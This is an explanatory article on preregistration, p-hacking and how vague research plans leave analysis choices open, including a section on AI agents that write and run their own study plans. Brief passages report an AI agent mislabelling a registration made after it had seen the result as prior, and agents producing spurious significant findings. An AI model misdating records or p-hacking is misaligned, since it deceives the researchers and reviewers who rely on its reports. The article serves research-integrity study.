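# Vague preregistrations and AI agents that write their own research plans

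## Preregistration, and AI agents that plan and run studies

A preregistration is a time-stamped research plan that researchers file before they see the results of a study. It sets out the question, the data they will use and how they will analyse them, so that readers can compare the finished paper with the plan. Economists and political scientists call the detailed form a pre-analysis plan. Medical researchers have had registries of clinical trials for decades. Psychologists and other social scientists took up the practice in large numbers during the 2010s, after it became clear how easily researchers can produce a finding from noise if they choose the analysis after seeing the data.

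AI systems now run studies, in some cases from choosing the question to revising the paper, and some also write the research plan. A plan helps only where it settles a choice that the researcher would otherwise make after seeing the results, and most preregistrations written by humans leave many such choices open.

### P-values and false positives

Suppose a bakery asks twenty people to compare bread from an old recipe with bread from a new one, and fifteen prefer the new. The new recipe may be better, or the bakery may have happened to pick tasters who liked it. To judge between these explanations, a statistician starts from a null hypothesis, usually the assumption that there is no effect. Here it means that nobody can tell the breads apart, so each answer is like a fair coin toss. If so, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would occur about 4.1% of the time. This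 is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model hold. A split of 14 to 6 would have a p-value of about 11.5%.

Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. This convention limits the rate of false positives, which are statistically significant results where there is no real effect. If the two recipes are indistinguishable, a bakery that runs this one test will wrongly announce a difference at most one time in twenty.

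In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written on behalf of the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) stress that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the data. A p-value's guarantee also covers only a single analysis, one that the researcher would have run whatever the data looked like.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

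The bakery could have asked about taste, texture and smell, and advertised whichever scored best. If a researcher runs *k* independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and no real effect exists, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is 9.75% for two tests and about 64% for twenty. A reader who sees only the significant result will still assume the false-positive rate is 5%.

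Researchers often face a handful of choices that look harmless one at a time: whether to collect more data, which observations to leave out, which groups to compare, and which background characteristics to adjust for. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called these researcher degrees of freedom, meaning choices in design, data handling, analysis and reporting that a researcher could reasonably make in more than one way. The three researchers then simulated how a few of these choices affect the false-positive rate. They generated random data for imaginary experiments in which the treatment had no effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and ran every analysis the imaginary researcher might have tried. Over 15,000 samples per scenario, they counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

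| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at p < .05 | False positives at p < .01 |
|---|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Test at 20 people per group, then add 10 per group and test again if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or for neither | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
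| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The first three together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

A researcher who uses all four freedoms is more likely than not to "find" an effect that does not exist. Even with a stricter threshold of 1%, the false positive rate is still above 20%, instead of 1%. Testing the data repeatedly raises the rate even without the other freedoms. A researcher who starts with ten people per group, tests again after each new one, and stops at the first significant result or at fifty per group gets a false positive 22% of the time.

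These rates assume a researcher who tries every option on the list and always reports a success, so they are not an estimate of how much of the published literature is wrong. But Simmons and colleagues also left several common freedoms off the list, including dropping participants and choosing among more than two outcomes.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment. Undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's age, but everything in that account was true, and it met the reporting standards of the time. Later in the same article, the researchers disclosed that 34 students had taken part, not the 20 first reported, and that a third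 group had listened to a children's song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also collected about a dozen measures, including father's age, and without adjusting for it the p-value was 0.33.

This behaviour is called p-hacking, which means choosing among analyses, knowingly or not, because of the p-values they give. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), in *False-Positive Citations*, recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to reach significance, and thought it wrong only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". Researchers can p-hack in good faith, because when several options are defensible and they hope for one result, the option that delivers it tends to look right. They can also do it without running many tests. Wasserstein and Lazar point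 out that a researcher who decides what to present based on the results compromises those results unless readers are told of the choice and its basis.

A related practice, hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing), changes the hypothesis rather than the analysis. Researchers fit a theory to a pattern in the data and then write the paper as though the theory had come first. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that this, too, can happen unintentionally, for instance through hindsight bias. Researchers cannot test an idea with the same data that led them to it. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, describe this as the difference between prediction and "postdiction", and say that scientists accept the difference in principle but ignore it in practice.

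This is why researchers distinguish confirmatory analysis, which they fix before they see the results, from exploratory analysis, which they choose afterwards. Exploratory analysis is legitimate and produces many hypotheses. But a threshold of p < 0.05 does not limit its false positive rate to 5%, so a surprising pattern needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

### Where preregistration came from

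The psychologist David Bakan described a small version of the problem in 1966. A two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions, while a one-sided test counts them in only one. A researcher who gets a p-value of 0.08 on a two-sided test can therefore halve it to 0.04 by seeing which way the difference points and switching to the one-sided test. A researcher who does this routinely has a false-positive rate of 10% rather than 5%. Bakan asked, with some irony, whether there should be a central registry where researchers would record their choice of test before collecting data, or whether they should mail themselves a letter so that the postmark would prove when they had chosen.

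According to Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, clinical trial registries began in the 1960s as a way to help doctors recruit patients, and people only later saw them as a remedy for publication bias, the tendency of trials without a significant result to stay unpublished. Maziarz dates mandatory registration of trials to 2000. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, at first asked for the treatment and the eligibility criteria but not for the main outcome or the analysis.

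Psychologists wanted the analysis in the plan as well. In 2013 Chris Chambers proposed Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the experiment is run. More researchers filed their plans online without this review. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, count 38 preregistrations on the OSF, a public research repository, in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019. Forms vary widely in how much detail they require. One OSF form requires only a narrative summary, AsPredicted (a separate platform) has eight questions, and the form for the Prereg Challenge, a competition with a thousand prizes of $1,000, had 26. Economists use pre-analysis plans for the same purpose, often in field experiments.

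According to Bakker and colleagues, preregistration is meant to ensure that researchers write a design and analysis plan in advance, post a public copy before they have results, and report every analysis in the plan. Reporting every analysis at least lets readers know how many tests there were. Researchers can still do exploratory work, and can even plan it and register it as exploratory.

### What a research agent does

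A research agent is an AI system that plans studies, writes and runs code, and reports results with little step-by-step direction. Research agents used for data analysis are usually coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which are language models that can read files and write and run programs on a computer.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a typical session. An economist gives a coding agent a folder of datasets and asks it what a minimum-wage increase does to employment. The instructions may name the exact statistical design or amount to "find me something interesting". The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on an estimate to report. It might look at both teenagers and adults and keep the group with the larger response.

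Here the problem of 2011 comes back in a form that Gunsilius and colleagues write down exactly. Let *D* be the data and *q* an analysis fixed in advance, with p-value *p_q*(*D*). If the null hypothesis of *q* is true, then for any threshold α,

Pr( *p_q*(*D*) ≤ α ) ≤ α.

When the agent picks *q* after looking at *D*, the relevant probability is Pr( *p_q*(*D*) ≤ α | the agent picked *q* ), which can exceed α. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to get a significant result, as long as its choice depends on the same data it then uses for the test. Fully specifying the analysis in the economist's first instruction would avoid the problem, but, as Gunsilius and colleagues observe, it would also remove much of the flexibility that makes an agent worth using, and it is not how people typically use one.

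Some agents also choose the research question. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent long instructions that included a hint to look at societal problems it could study with open data, but let the agent choose the topic. In each of five runs, the agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, dropped those that lacked usable data or were too close to earlier work, and had a different model critique its top five. It then chose one, saved its plans in a dated record before running the experiments that used them, ran the analyses on a laptop and drafted a paper. A model from another company reran the study and reviewed the draft, which the agent then revised. The drafts took 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, with no research advice from a human. AI reviewers from two further companies rated the finished papers at or near the level of a scientific workshop.

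Most use of AI agents is more modest. For Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers questioned 1,260 researchers in February and March 2026. They found that 20% of quantitative social scientists used coding agents more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, and in single digits in public health, education and communication research. Nearly all of the users (97%) had the agent write code for analysing data.

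The sample was not representative. Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered free access to its own product, which probably attracted curious people and raised the figures. The question also covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop application. The answers date from early 2026, which is a while ago in this field.

### When the agent writes the plan

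If an agent can p-hack just by doing its ordinary work, preregistration is the obvious remedy, and agents can draft a preregistration as readily as any other document. Two cases from late 2026 illustrate what can happen when they do.

In the last of Fujimura's five runs, the agent tested whether satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. Before seeing any results, it wrote a rule for qualifying its main claim. Control analyses with scrambled data then produced changes as large as those from the real data, but the draft's abstract presented the improvement without applying the rule. The reviewing model caught the omission, and the final paper states that the improvement was not established. The reviewer could catch it because the agent's rule was specific enough to check the draft against.

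The other case concerns the date of a preregistration. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up a series of studies under Dong's direction. Nearly all of the analyses were registered in advance. One registration came a day after the agent had computed the result it covered, but was described in its own text as coming before. Dong discloses this and reports that the document was withdrawn.

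Both failures left a trace, a broken rule in one case and a false date in the other, but a vague plan leaves none. Suppose an agent proposes to estimate the effect of a wage increase on employment, "excluding outliers and adjusting for relevant characteristics". The reviewer, the person or system that must approve the plan before the study runs, finds this sensible and approves it. If there are two plausible populations, three ordinary rules for outliers and two reasonable sets of adjustments, the agent can later run any of twelve analyses and report that it followed the plan.

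*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that when AI models are the subjects of a study, another run takes almost no effort, so effort no longer limits how many analyses researchers can search through. The same presumably holds when the AI is the analyst, and agents asked for a compelling finding in data with no real effects have reported significant ones more often than not. The reviewer of the wage study is reading a plan written by the same system that will make every choice the plan leaves open.

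## When a plan binds its author

A plan binds its author if it permits only one confirmatory analysis for each dataset that might come in. The plan in the wage study did not bind the agent, which could run any of twelve analyses and truthfully report that it had followed the plan. This standard is demanding, and a plan can look thorough without meeting it.

### Specific, precise and exhaustive

*Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 researcher degrees of freedom, from the wording of the hypothesis to the reporting of the result. Wicherts and colleagues argue that a preregistration must be specific, precise and exhaustive to remove these degrees of freedom. A specific plan describes every step from the hypothesis to the final report. A precise plan allows only one interpretation of each step.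 An exhaustive plan also rules out any further steps. A researcher who writes "we will test hypothesis A" can still test hypothesis B without breaking the plan, which is why Wicherts and colleagues call "only" the key word in the confirmatory part of a plan.

Bakker and colleagues illustrate the requirements with the sentence "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale". It names a standard questionnaire, but the researcher can still use all or some of the questions and combine the answers in several ways. Wicherts and colleagues point out that, with any such questionnaire, a researcher might collapse five-point answers into two categories, drop questions that correlate poorly with the rest, or give some questions more weight. A sentence that met all three requirements would specify how participants answer the questions, how the researcher scores and combines the answers, and what happens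 to missing or impossible ones. It would also state that the researcher will measure self-esteem in no other way.

Bakker and colleagues turned these requirements into a scale from 0 to 3, which they applied to 29 of the 34 degrees of freedom. A plan scores 0 on an item if it does not restrict the choice, 1 if it partly restricts the choice, 2 if it is specific and precise, and 3 if it is also exhaustive. The table shows their item on outliers (extreme observations), with invented wording for the wage study.

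| Score | What the plan contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about outliers | None |
| 1 | A mention of outliers, but no reproducible definition or no reproducible treatment | "We will exclude outliers." |
| 2 | A reproducible definition and a reproducible treatment | "We will drop every firm whose workforce more than doubled, or shrank by more than half, during the study." |
| 3 | The same, with other methods ruled out | The sentence above, plus "We will drop no other firm as an outlier." |

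Scores of 3 were rare, and Bakker and colleagues concede that their top grade may be too strict, since one could argue that filing a plan already means promising not to depart from it. That argument seems fair for a rule like the one about firms, because a researcher who states one definition of an outlier and then uses another has contradicted the plan. It is less convincing for additions. Testing a second hypothesis or measuring a second outcome doesn't contradict a plan that mentions just the first, so the plan needs the word "only" to rule them out.

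### The two programmers

Olken's economics paper *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (2015) suggests a quicker check, which is to imagine two programmers each using the plan to prepare the data for the outcome variable. Both should be able to do it without asking questions, and they should get the same answer. If a tutoring programme is meant to raise test scores, the programmers need to know which tests count, whether to use the score itself or the improvement since the start, whether to convert it to a percentile or a pass/fail result, and how to combine reading with mathematics.

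*Pre-Analysis Plans* (Ofosu and Posner, 2023) used Olken's test to grade real plans, and applied it to the main explanatory variable as well as the outcome. A promise to "create an index" fails if the plan does not explain how. Longer descriptions can fail too. One type of plan the paper describes defines a family's wealth by the condition of its home, the assets it owns and the number of days its members go without food. A programmer would still have to ask which assets to count, and what to do if some members ate and others did not.

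*How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (Kahan, Forbes and Cro, 2019) applies much the same standard to the entire main analysis of a clinical trial. A third party should be able to carry out that analysis from the plan alone. The paper recommends writing the analysis code in advance and trying it on made-up data. If researchers cannot write the code, the plan is probably unfinished.

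Nine teams of researchers have in effect taken Olken's test, using a published medical study instead of a preregistration. Anna Ostropolets and colleagues asked each team to reconstruct the study's patient group from its description. All the teams had the same clinical codes and tools, so they could differ only in how they interpreted the logic. According to the abstract quoted in *Forking paths in medical research! A study with 9 research teams* (2023), the teams on average fully matched the reference version on only four of the ten criteria for including patients. Their groups ranged from a third of the reference size to ten times that size.

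Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Two programmers may agree because they trained in the same place and fill gaps in the plan the same way. Their agreement also covers only the data they were given, so a plan with no rule for missing answers will pass if nobody skipped a question.

### A formal definition

To cover data that nobody has seen yet, let *D* be any dataset the study might produce, and let *A*(*D*) be the set of permitted analyses, meaning those that a fair reader would accept as following the plan's wording if *D* came in. An analysis here is the whole route from raw data to verdict. It includes which observations to keep, how to compute the outcome, which test to run and what result would count as support for the hypothesis. Writing |*A*(*D*)| for the number of analyses in the set, the plan binds if

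|*A*(*D*)| = 1 for every possible *D*.

For the wage plan the number is at least 12.

A plan can meet the definition and still prescribe different analyses for different datasets. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a trial in which some patients' outcomes are missing. The researchers could analyse only the patients with complete data or use multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and combines the results. A plan could prescribe imputation if more than 5% of outcomes are missing and a complete-case analysis otherwise. *A*(*D*) would then contain only the complete-case analysis if 3% are missing, and only the imputation if 8% are missing, provided the plan also specifies how to impute. Kahan and colleagues call such a rule deterministic, because two people who follow it are guaranteed to get the same result.

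A plan can contain many such branches and still bind its author. Ten separate rules of the form "if the data look like this, do that; otherwise do the other" create up to 2^10 = 1,024 possible routes, but any given dataset determines exactly one. If the plan instead leaves ten yes-or-no choices open, the researcher can take any of 1,024 routes with the same dataset.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write the researcher's choices as a function φ(*y*) of the data *y*. Without written rules, outsiders see only the choices made for the dataset that occurred. A binding plan specifies the whole function in advance. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) takes preregistration to mean this, but warns that analysts may be unable to express their intuitions as such a function. Olken has a similar worry about economics, where the question behind a paper's fourth table often depends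 on the answer in its third. Spelling out every such chain can overwhelm even a committed planner.

A binding plan can still be a bad one. Suppose a researcher promises to test ten independent outcomes and report whichever has the smallest p-value. The plan leaves nothing to decide, yet if no real effect exists, it yields a significant result about 40% of the time. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), Gelman and Loken make the general point that choosing the analysis by a fixed rule based on the data does not remove the problem of multiple comparisons. Kahan and colleagues likewise warn against using p-values to choose which background variables to adjust for, even under a deterministic rule. But because a binding plan makes the procedure known, a statistician can simulate the ten-outcome test, find the 40% false-positive rate and set a stricter threshold. Nobody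 can do that reliably for a decision the researcher has yet to make.

### Five ways to leave a choice open

Suppose a company asks a research agent to find out whether a new training method makes a language model more honest. The agent submits this (invented) plan:

> We expect the method to change honesty, and the effect may depend on task difficulty. We will measure honesty on ten benchmarks and exclude anomalous runs.

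A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule, and a run is one round of training and testing the model. The plan fails to bind its author in five ways. A reviewer in a hurry might well approve it anyway, because it has a hypothesis, a way of measuring the outcome and an exclusion rule.

"Anomalous" is vague, so a plan that uses the word needs to define it. A run that crashed halfway is surely anomalous, but one that finished with a surprisingly low score may or may not be. Bakker, writing for the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF, gives a similar example from psychology. A plan to remove participants who "do not follow the instructions seriously" could apply to people who gave the same answer to every question, answered very quickly or answered very slowly.

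An ambiguous sentence has two or more readings, each of which may be exact. "Honesty will be measured on ten benchmarks" could mean that the agent will average ten scores into one result or report ten separate results. Defining "honesty" would not settle which is meant, so the author has to choose a reading. Bakker reports that it was sometimes unclear whether a real preregistration contained one hypothesis or a separate one for each outcome.

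Silence means that a plan omits a choice somebody will have to make. The honesty plan does not name the benchmarks, the comparison model, the number of runs or the statistical test. Studies of language models also involve choices that most preregistration forms leave out. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* lists the exact wording of the prompts, the version of the model, the setting that controls how random its answers are, and the number of retries after a failed answer. If the model refuses to answer, the researcher can drop the refusal, try again or count it as a separate category.

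Such details can reverse a conclusion. The same paper describes a simulation of anchoring in language models, where anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, outlier rule and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

A plan can also sound definite about its design and still leave the analysis open. Wicherts and colleagues consider an experiment with three conditions. If the plan does not specify which conditions to compare, a researcher can compare all three, compare any two, or merge two and compare them with the third, which makes seven possible analyses.

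A long list of outcomes leaves a choice open even when every item is exact. If the agent named all ten benchmarks and defined each score, it could still build its paper around the two that improved, unless the plan also had a rule for turning the ten results into one verdict. With such a rule, a plan can list any number of outcomes and still bind its author.

The last way is to reserve judgment, with phrases such as "as appropriate" or "if necessary". Kahan and colleagues quote a trial protocol under which transforming the outcome "may be undertaken" to suit the assumptions of the statistical model and accommodate outliers. The meaning of "may" is already clear, so clearer language would not make the clause binding. A binding branch states a condition and an action, but this clause states only the action and leaves the researcher to decide when to take it. In the honesty plan, "possibly"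 likewise lets the agent choose whether to split the tasks by difficulty.

Real plans often combine several of these. The trial protocol also kept some background variables in the analysis if they were "significant or quasi-significant", without defining "quasi-significant", and included no method for handling missing data. Kahan and colleagues' rewritten version keeps all of those variables, drops the transformations, specifies the model in full and ends with the commands to run it.

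### Open choices and deviations

A deviation is an analysis that the plan does not permit, or in the notation above, one outside *A*(*D*). For example, a researcher deviates by fitting a statistical model with a different method from the one the plan names. Choosing among several permitted analyses is not a deviation, however much the results influenced the choice.

Readers can find deviations by comparing a paper with its plan, but only where the plan was specific. If the plan left a choice open, whatever the researcher did will match it. A paper without deviations may therefore reflect a disciplined researcher or a plan that almost any analysis would have satisfied. For this reason, Ofosu and Posner graded the clarity of each plan separately from how faithfully the paper followed it.

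Deviations can also be justified. Olken recalls a study of scholarships in Kenya in which lightning struck a school. Some people in the community connected the strike with the organisation running the programme, and several schools withdrew. The researchers left those schools out of some of their analyses. No planner would have foreseen the lightning, but the rule "We will analyse every school for which we have data, whatever happens" would still apply. Researchers who depart from that rule by leaving out the schools that withdrew can report the deviation and explain it, and readers can judge their reason.

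### Two hard cases

"We will recruit at least 100 participants" contains an exact number and no vague words, but it does not bind the researcher because it sets a minimum without specifying when to stop. To apply the definition, think of *D* as everyone who would take part if recruitment never stopped. The plan permits the researcher to stop after 100 people, or 101, or 160, and to check the results before deciding. Bakker and colleagues note that even the more detailed of the two OSF forms they studied allows this wording. "We will recruit the first 100 people who sign up, and no more" would specify when to stop.

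A plan that never mentions outliers is harder to judge. Bakker and colleagues observe that the researcher may intend to remove none, or may intend to decide later. The rest of the plan can show which. If it commits the researcher to analysing every participant who finishes the study, removing an extreme value is a deviation, even though the plan doesn't mention outliers. Without such a commitment, the answer depends on what is customary. In a field where researchers routinely remove extreme values, a fair reader would accept an analysis with or without them, so the choice is open. The honesty plan also doesn't mention refusals or garbled answers. Custom offers little help there because, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* notes, many choices of this kind have no principled default.

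## How much published preregistrations leave open

Most published preregistrations state a hypothesis and a main outcome, but far fewer specify how the researchers will handle outliers, missing answers or control variables. Several teams have measured this by scoring plans choice by choice. Most of the plans come from psychology, economics and political science, and nearly all date from 2011 to 2020. Scoring methods varied between teams, and one of the researchers who coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" has objected in detail to the strictest scoring.

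### Psychology plans on two forms

Bakker and colleagues drew random samples of public plans from the OSF in August 2016. Fifty-three plans used an "unstructured" form, which contained little besides questions about whether the researchers had already collected or looked at their data. Another 52 used the "structured" 26-question Prereg Challenge form. Nearly nine in ten plans were for psychology studies. Two coders separately scored each plan on the 0-to-3 scale for all 29 degrees of freedom, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

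The median plan averaged 0.57 out of 3 on the unstructured form and 0.81 on the structured one. If you picked one plan of each kind at random, the structured plan would have the higher score about three times in four. But even the best plan averaged only 1.47. The scale partly explains the low scores, because on four items a plan could score only 0 or 3, and it had to explicitly rule out additions to get the 3. Still, a plan that settled every other choice without explicitly ruling out additions would have averaged about 1.7, which is higher than any plan in the study.

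The table shows how often plans left a choice completely unrestricted (a score of 0) and how often they settled it (a score of 2 or 3). The other plans partly restricted the choice, or the item did not apply to them.

| Choice | Unrestricted, unstructured form | Unrestricted, structured form | Settled, unstructured form | Settled, structured form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the hypothesis | 21% | 35% | 79% | 65% |
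| Statistical model | 38% | 2% | 23% | 33% |
| Which participants to include | 45% | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| How to score the main outcome | 57% | 44% | 11% | 10% |
| When to stop collecting data | 57% | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% | 9% | 23% |
| Missing data | 81% | 29% | 0% | 6% |
| Significance threshold and similar criteria | 85% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Switching to another main outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

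The structured form did more to make researchers address a choice than to make them settle it. For example, 29% of structured plans placed no restriction on how missing data would be handled, compared with 81% of plans on the other form. But most structured plans mentioned missing data without giving a procedure, and only 6% had a rule that somebody else could have followed. The structured form's advantage tended to be largest where it included a specific question about the choice.

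The bottom row shows that no plan explicitly ruled out another main outcome. This is weak evidence about what researchers intended, because they may have thought that restriction was too obvious to state.

More worryingly, when the two coders counted a plan's hypotheses before scoring it, they got the same number for only 14% of plans. The structured form did not help (13%, against 15% for the unstructured one). Some of the disagreement may be the coders' fault, as Bakker and colleagues allow that they might have needed more training. But the same coders gave matching scores on the 29 items about 75% of the time, so they could usually agree about what a plan contained. If two trained readers cannot agree on how many hypotheses a plan has, other readers will not know how many chances the researchers had to get a false positive.

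The comparison between the two forms is less reliable than the finding that both scored low. Researchers chose which form to use, and those who wanted to commit themselves may have preferred the longer one. Staff at the Center for Open Science had also checked the structured plans for completeness as part of the competition. The coders could see which form they were reading.

### Economics and political science

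Ofosu and Posner read 195 pre-analysis plans registered between 2011 and 2016 in the registries of the American Economic Association and Evidence in Governance and Politics, a research network. Nine in ten plans described field or survey experiments. Ofosu and Posner applied Olken's two-programmer test to the main variables. This standard is easier to meet than Bakker's top grade because a plan can pass without ruling anything out.

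By this standard, most plans were clear about the core of the study. Ninety percent had clear hypotheses, 93% clearly defined the treatment or main explanatory variable, 77% clearly defined the main outcome, and 68% made the precise statistical model clear. But only 37% specified how the researchers would calculate standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate and so help determine its p-value. In 44% of plans, readers could not tell how many control variables the researchers meant to use.

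Plans were much weaker on what to do if something went wrong.

| Problem | Plans with a rule for it |
|---|---|
| Missing values, or participants who drop out | 25% |
| Treatment and control groups that differ by chance | 20% |
| Participants who do not comply with the treatment | 13% |
| Outliers | 8% |

A research group can cover such gaps with standard operating procedures, which are written default rules for whatever an individual plan omits. Only 3% of the plans relied on them.

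Many plans also had a large number of clear hypotheses. About a third (34%) had between one and five, while 47% had more than ten and 8% had more than fifty. One safeguard is to mark a few hypotheses as primary, and 60% of the plans with more than five hypotheses did separate primary from secondary ones. But well over half of those plans still had more than five primary hypotheses. Another safeguard is to correct for multiple testing, which means requiring stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows. Of the plans with more than five hypotheses, 29% promised such a correction.

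For 93 of the plans, Ofosu and Posner could compare the hypotheses with a published article or working paper. In 61% of cases, the researchers reported results for every primary hypothesis, either in the main text or in an appendix. When secondary hypotheses are also counted, the median paper left out a quarter of the registered hypotheses. Fewer papers added hypotheses, but 18% tested some that were not in the plan, and in 82% of those the researchers did not tell readers. Ofosu and Posner think that page limits, a wish for a readable story and requests from editors explain many of the omissions. Whatever the reason, omissions mislead readers, because if a paper leaves out five of twenty registered tests, it looks as if there were only fifteen.

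### Gambling research and later psychology studies

Researchers who took up preregistration later did not do much better. Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, used Bakker's scale to compare 53 plans for gambling studies, registered between 2017 and 2020, with the 52 structured plans. The median scores were similar, at 0.83 for the gambling plans and 0.81 for the earlier sample, although the researchers had expected the gambling plans to score lower because the field had only recently begun to discuss such practices. The gambling plans were clearer about sampling and the direction of the hypothesis, but averaged somewhat lower on outliers and missing data.

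Members of Heirene's team had written 17 of the 53 plans. Those averaged 1.27, against 0.83 for the rest. One plan averaged 2.64, which shows that a plan can leave very little open, though two of the researchers had written it specifically to do well on the scale.

The study also helps explain why Bakker's coders could not agree on the number of hypotheses. One gambling plan predicted that scratch cards with information about unclaimed prizes would make people think they were likelier to win, feel more excited, have a stronger urge to gamble and buy more cards. The plan listed these four predictions as a single hypothesis, though each could have been tested separately. Eleven plans had hypotheses like this. The average plan had about four hypotheses when each numbered item was counted once, and 6.4 when each prediction was counted separately. The longest list grew from 22 to 44.

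*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) has the largest psychology sample, 300 studies and their plans. The researchers scored the plans for "producibility", the degree to which somebody could properly conduct the study from the information available. Under the project's own preregistration, *The effectiveness of preregistration* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues), coders would pick one hypothesis from each study and give 0, 1 or 2 points to each of five parts of its plan: the two variables, the data collection, the statistical model and the criteria for drawing a conclusion. The sampled papers had all either won a Prereg Challenge prize or carried a journal's preregistration badge.

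Even so, van den Akker and colleagues found that the plans often lacked methodological details, though they described variables better than other parts of the study. The team expected later plans to be stricter than earlier ones, and replication plans to be stricter than plans for original studies, but found neither difference. In the gambling sample, median scores rose from 0.73 in 2017 to 0.98 in 2019, then fell to 0.86 in 2020. This is weak evidence of progress because only four of the plans dated from 2017 and Heirene's team had written about a third of the sample.

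Preregistrations look more complete under a more lenient count. Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors*, examined plans for articles that psychologists at institutions in German-speaking countries published in 2020. According to Bielefeld University, where one of the researchers works, the team coded 146 plans. It checked for six elements: the expected pattern of results, the measures, the planned sample size, the exclusion criteria, the planned analyses and a time stamp. About half of the plans had all six. Plans for articles in journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) were no more complete.

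Plans in economics and political science look similar on a comparable count. Heirene and colleagues report that 49.7% of the plans in Ofosu and Posner's sample gave enough detail on all four items counted, which were hypotheses, main outcomes, treatments and statistical models. Neither this count nor the earlier one has an item for missing data, and this one also has none for outliers. A plan could therefore pass either count and still leave open some of the choices that the strict scoring found most neglected.

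### What studies of deviations can miss

Other research compares papers with their plans to find deviations. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, did this for every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two of the 27 preregistered studies followed their plans completely. One study disclosed all of its deviations, and nine disclosed none.

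These figures count deviations rather than open choices, and a vaguer plan is harder to deviate from, so they can't simply be added to the scores above as further proof that preregistrations are weak. Claesen and colleagues are mainly concerned with disclosure, because readers who do not check the plan may assume that the researchers followed it.

The gambling study shows how vagueness hides deviations. Heirene and colleagues compared 20 of the preregistered studies with the resulting articles and found undeclared deviations in 13 of them. For 40.6% of their ratings, though, they could not tell whether the researchers had deviated, usually because the plan was too vague. Outliers are the clearest case. The coders recorded no undeclared deviations in how outliers were treated, but few plans had a rule to deviate from. One study followed its plan, and one declared and explained a change. In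 17 of the remaining 18, the plan did not contain enough information for a comparison, and in 14 of those the article didn't either.

For each of the five parts, Van den Akker and colleagues planned to multiply a strictness score (0 to 2) by a consistency score (1 if the paper matches the plan, 0 if it doesn't), then add up the products for a maximum of 10. Suppose a plan partly specifies the first variable (1 point), fully specifies the second (2), partly specifies the data collection (1) and leaves the model and the criteria open (0 each). If the researchers keep to both variables but change the data collection, the total is 1×1 + 2×1 + 1×0 + 0 + 0 = 3. A choice left open always scores 0, so a vague plan cannot get credit for being easy to follow.

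Some evidence suggests that researchers follow specific rules once they have written them. In Ofosu and Posner's sample, every study whose plan had a rule for missing data, non-compliance or outliers followed it in the paper. These studies were few, and people who write such rules may be unusually careful. However, fourteen papers used a different statistical model from the one in their plan, and only one of them mentioned the change.

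Spitzer, Kroeger and Mueller, in *Restriction of researcher degrees of freedom through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative (PRP-QUANT)*, studied plans written with a structured template for quantitative psychology and found undeclared deviations in 73.68% of the articles. This high rate does not mean the template produced worse plans than a vaguer form would have, because readers have more chances to catch a deviation when researchers commit to more details.

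### The dispute over scoring

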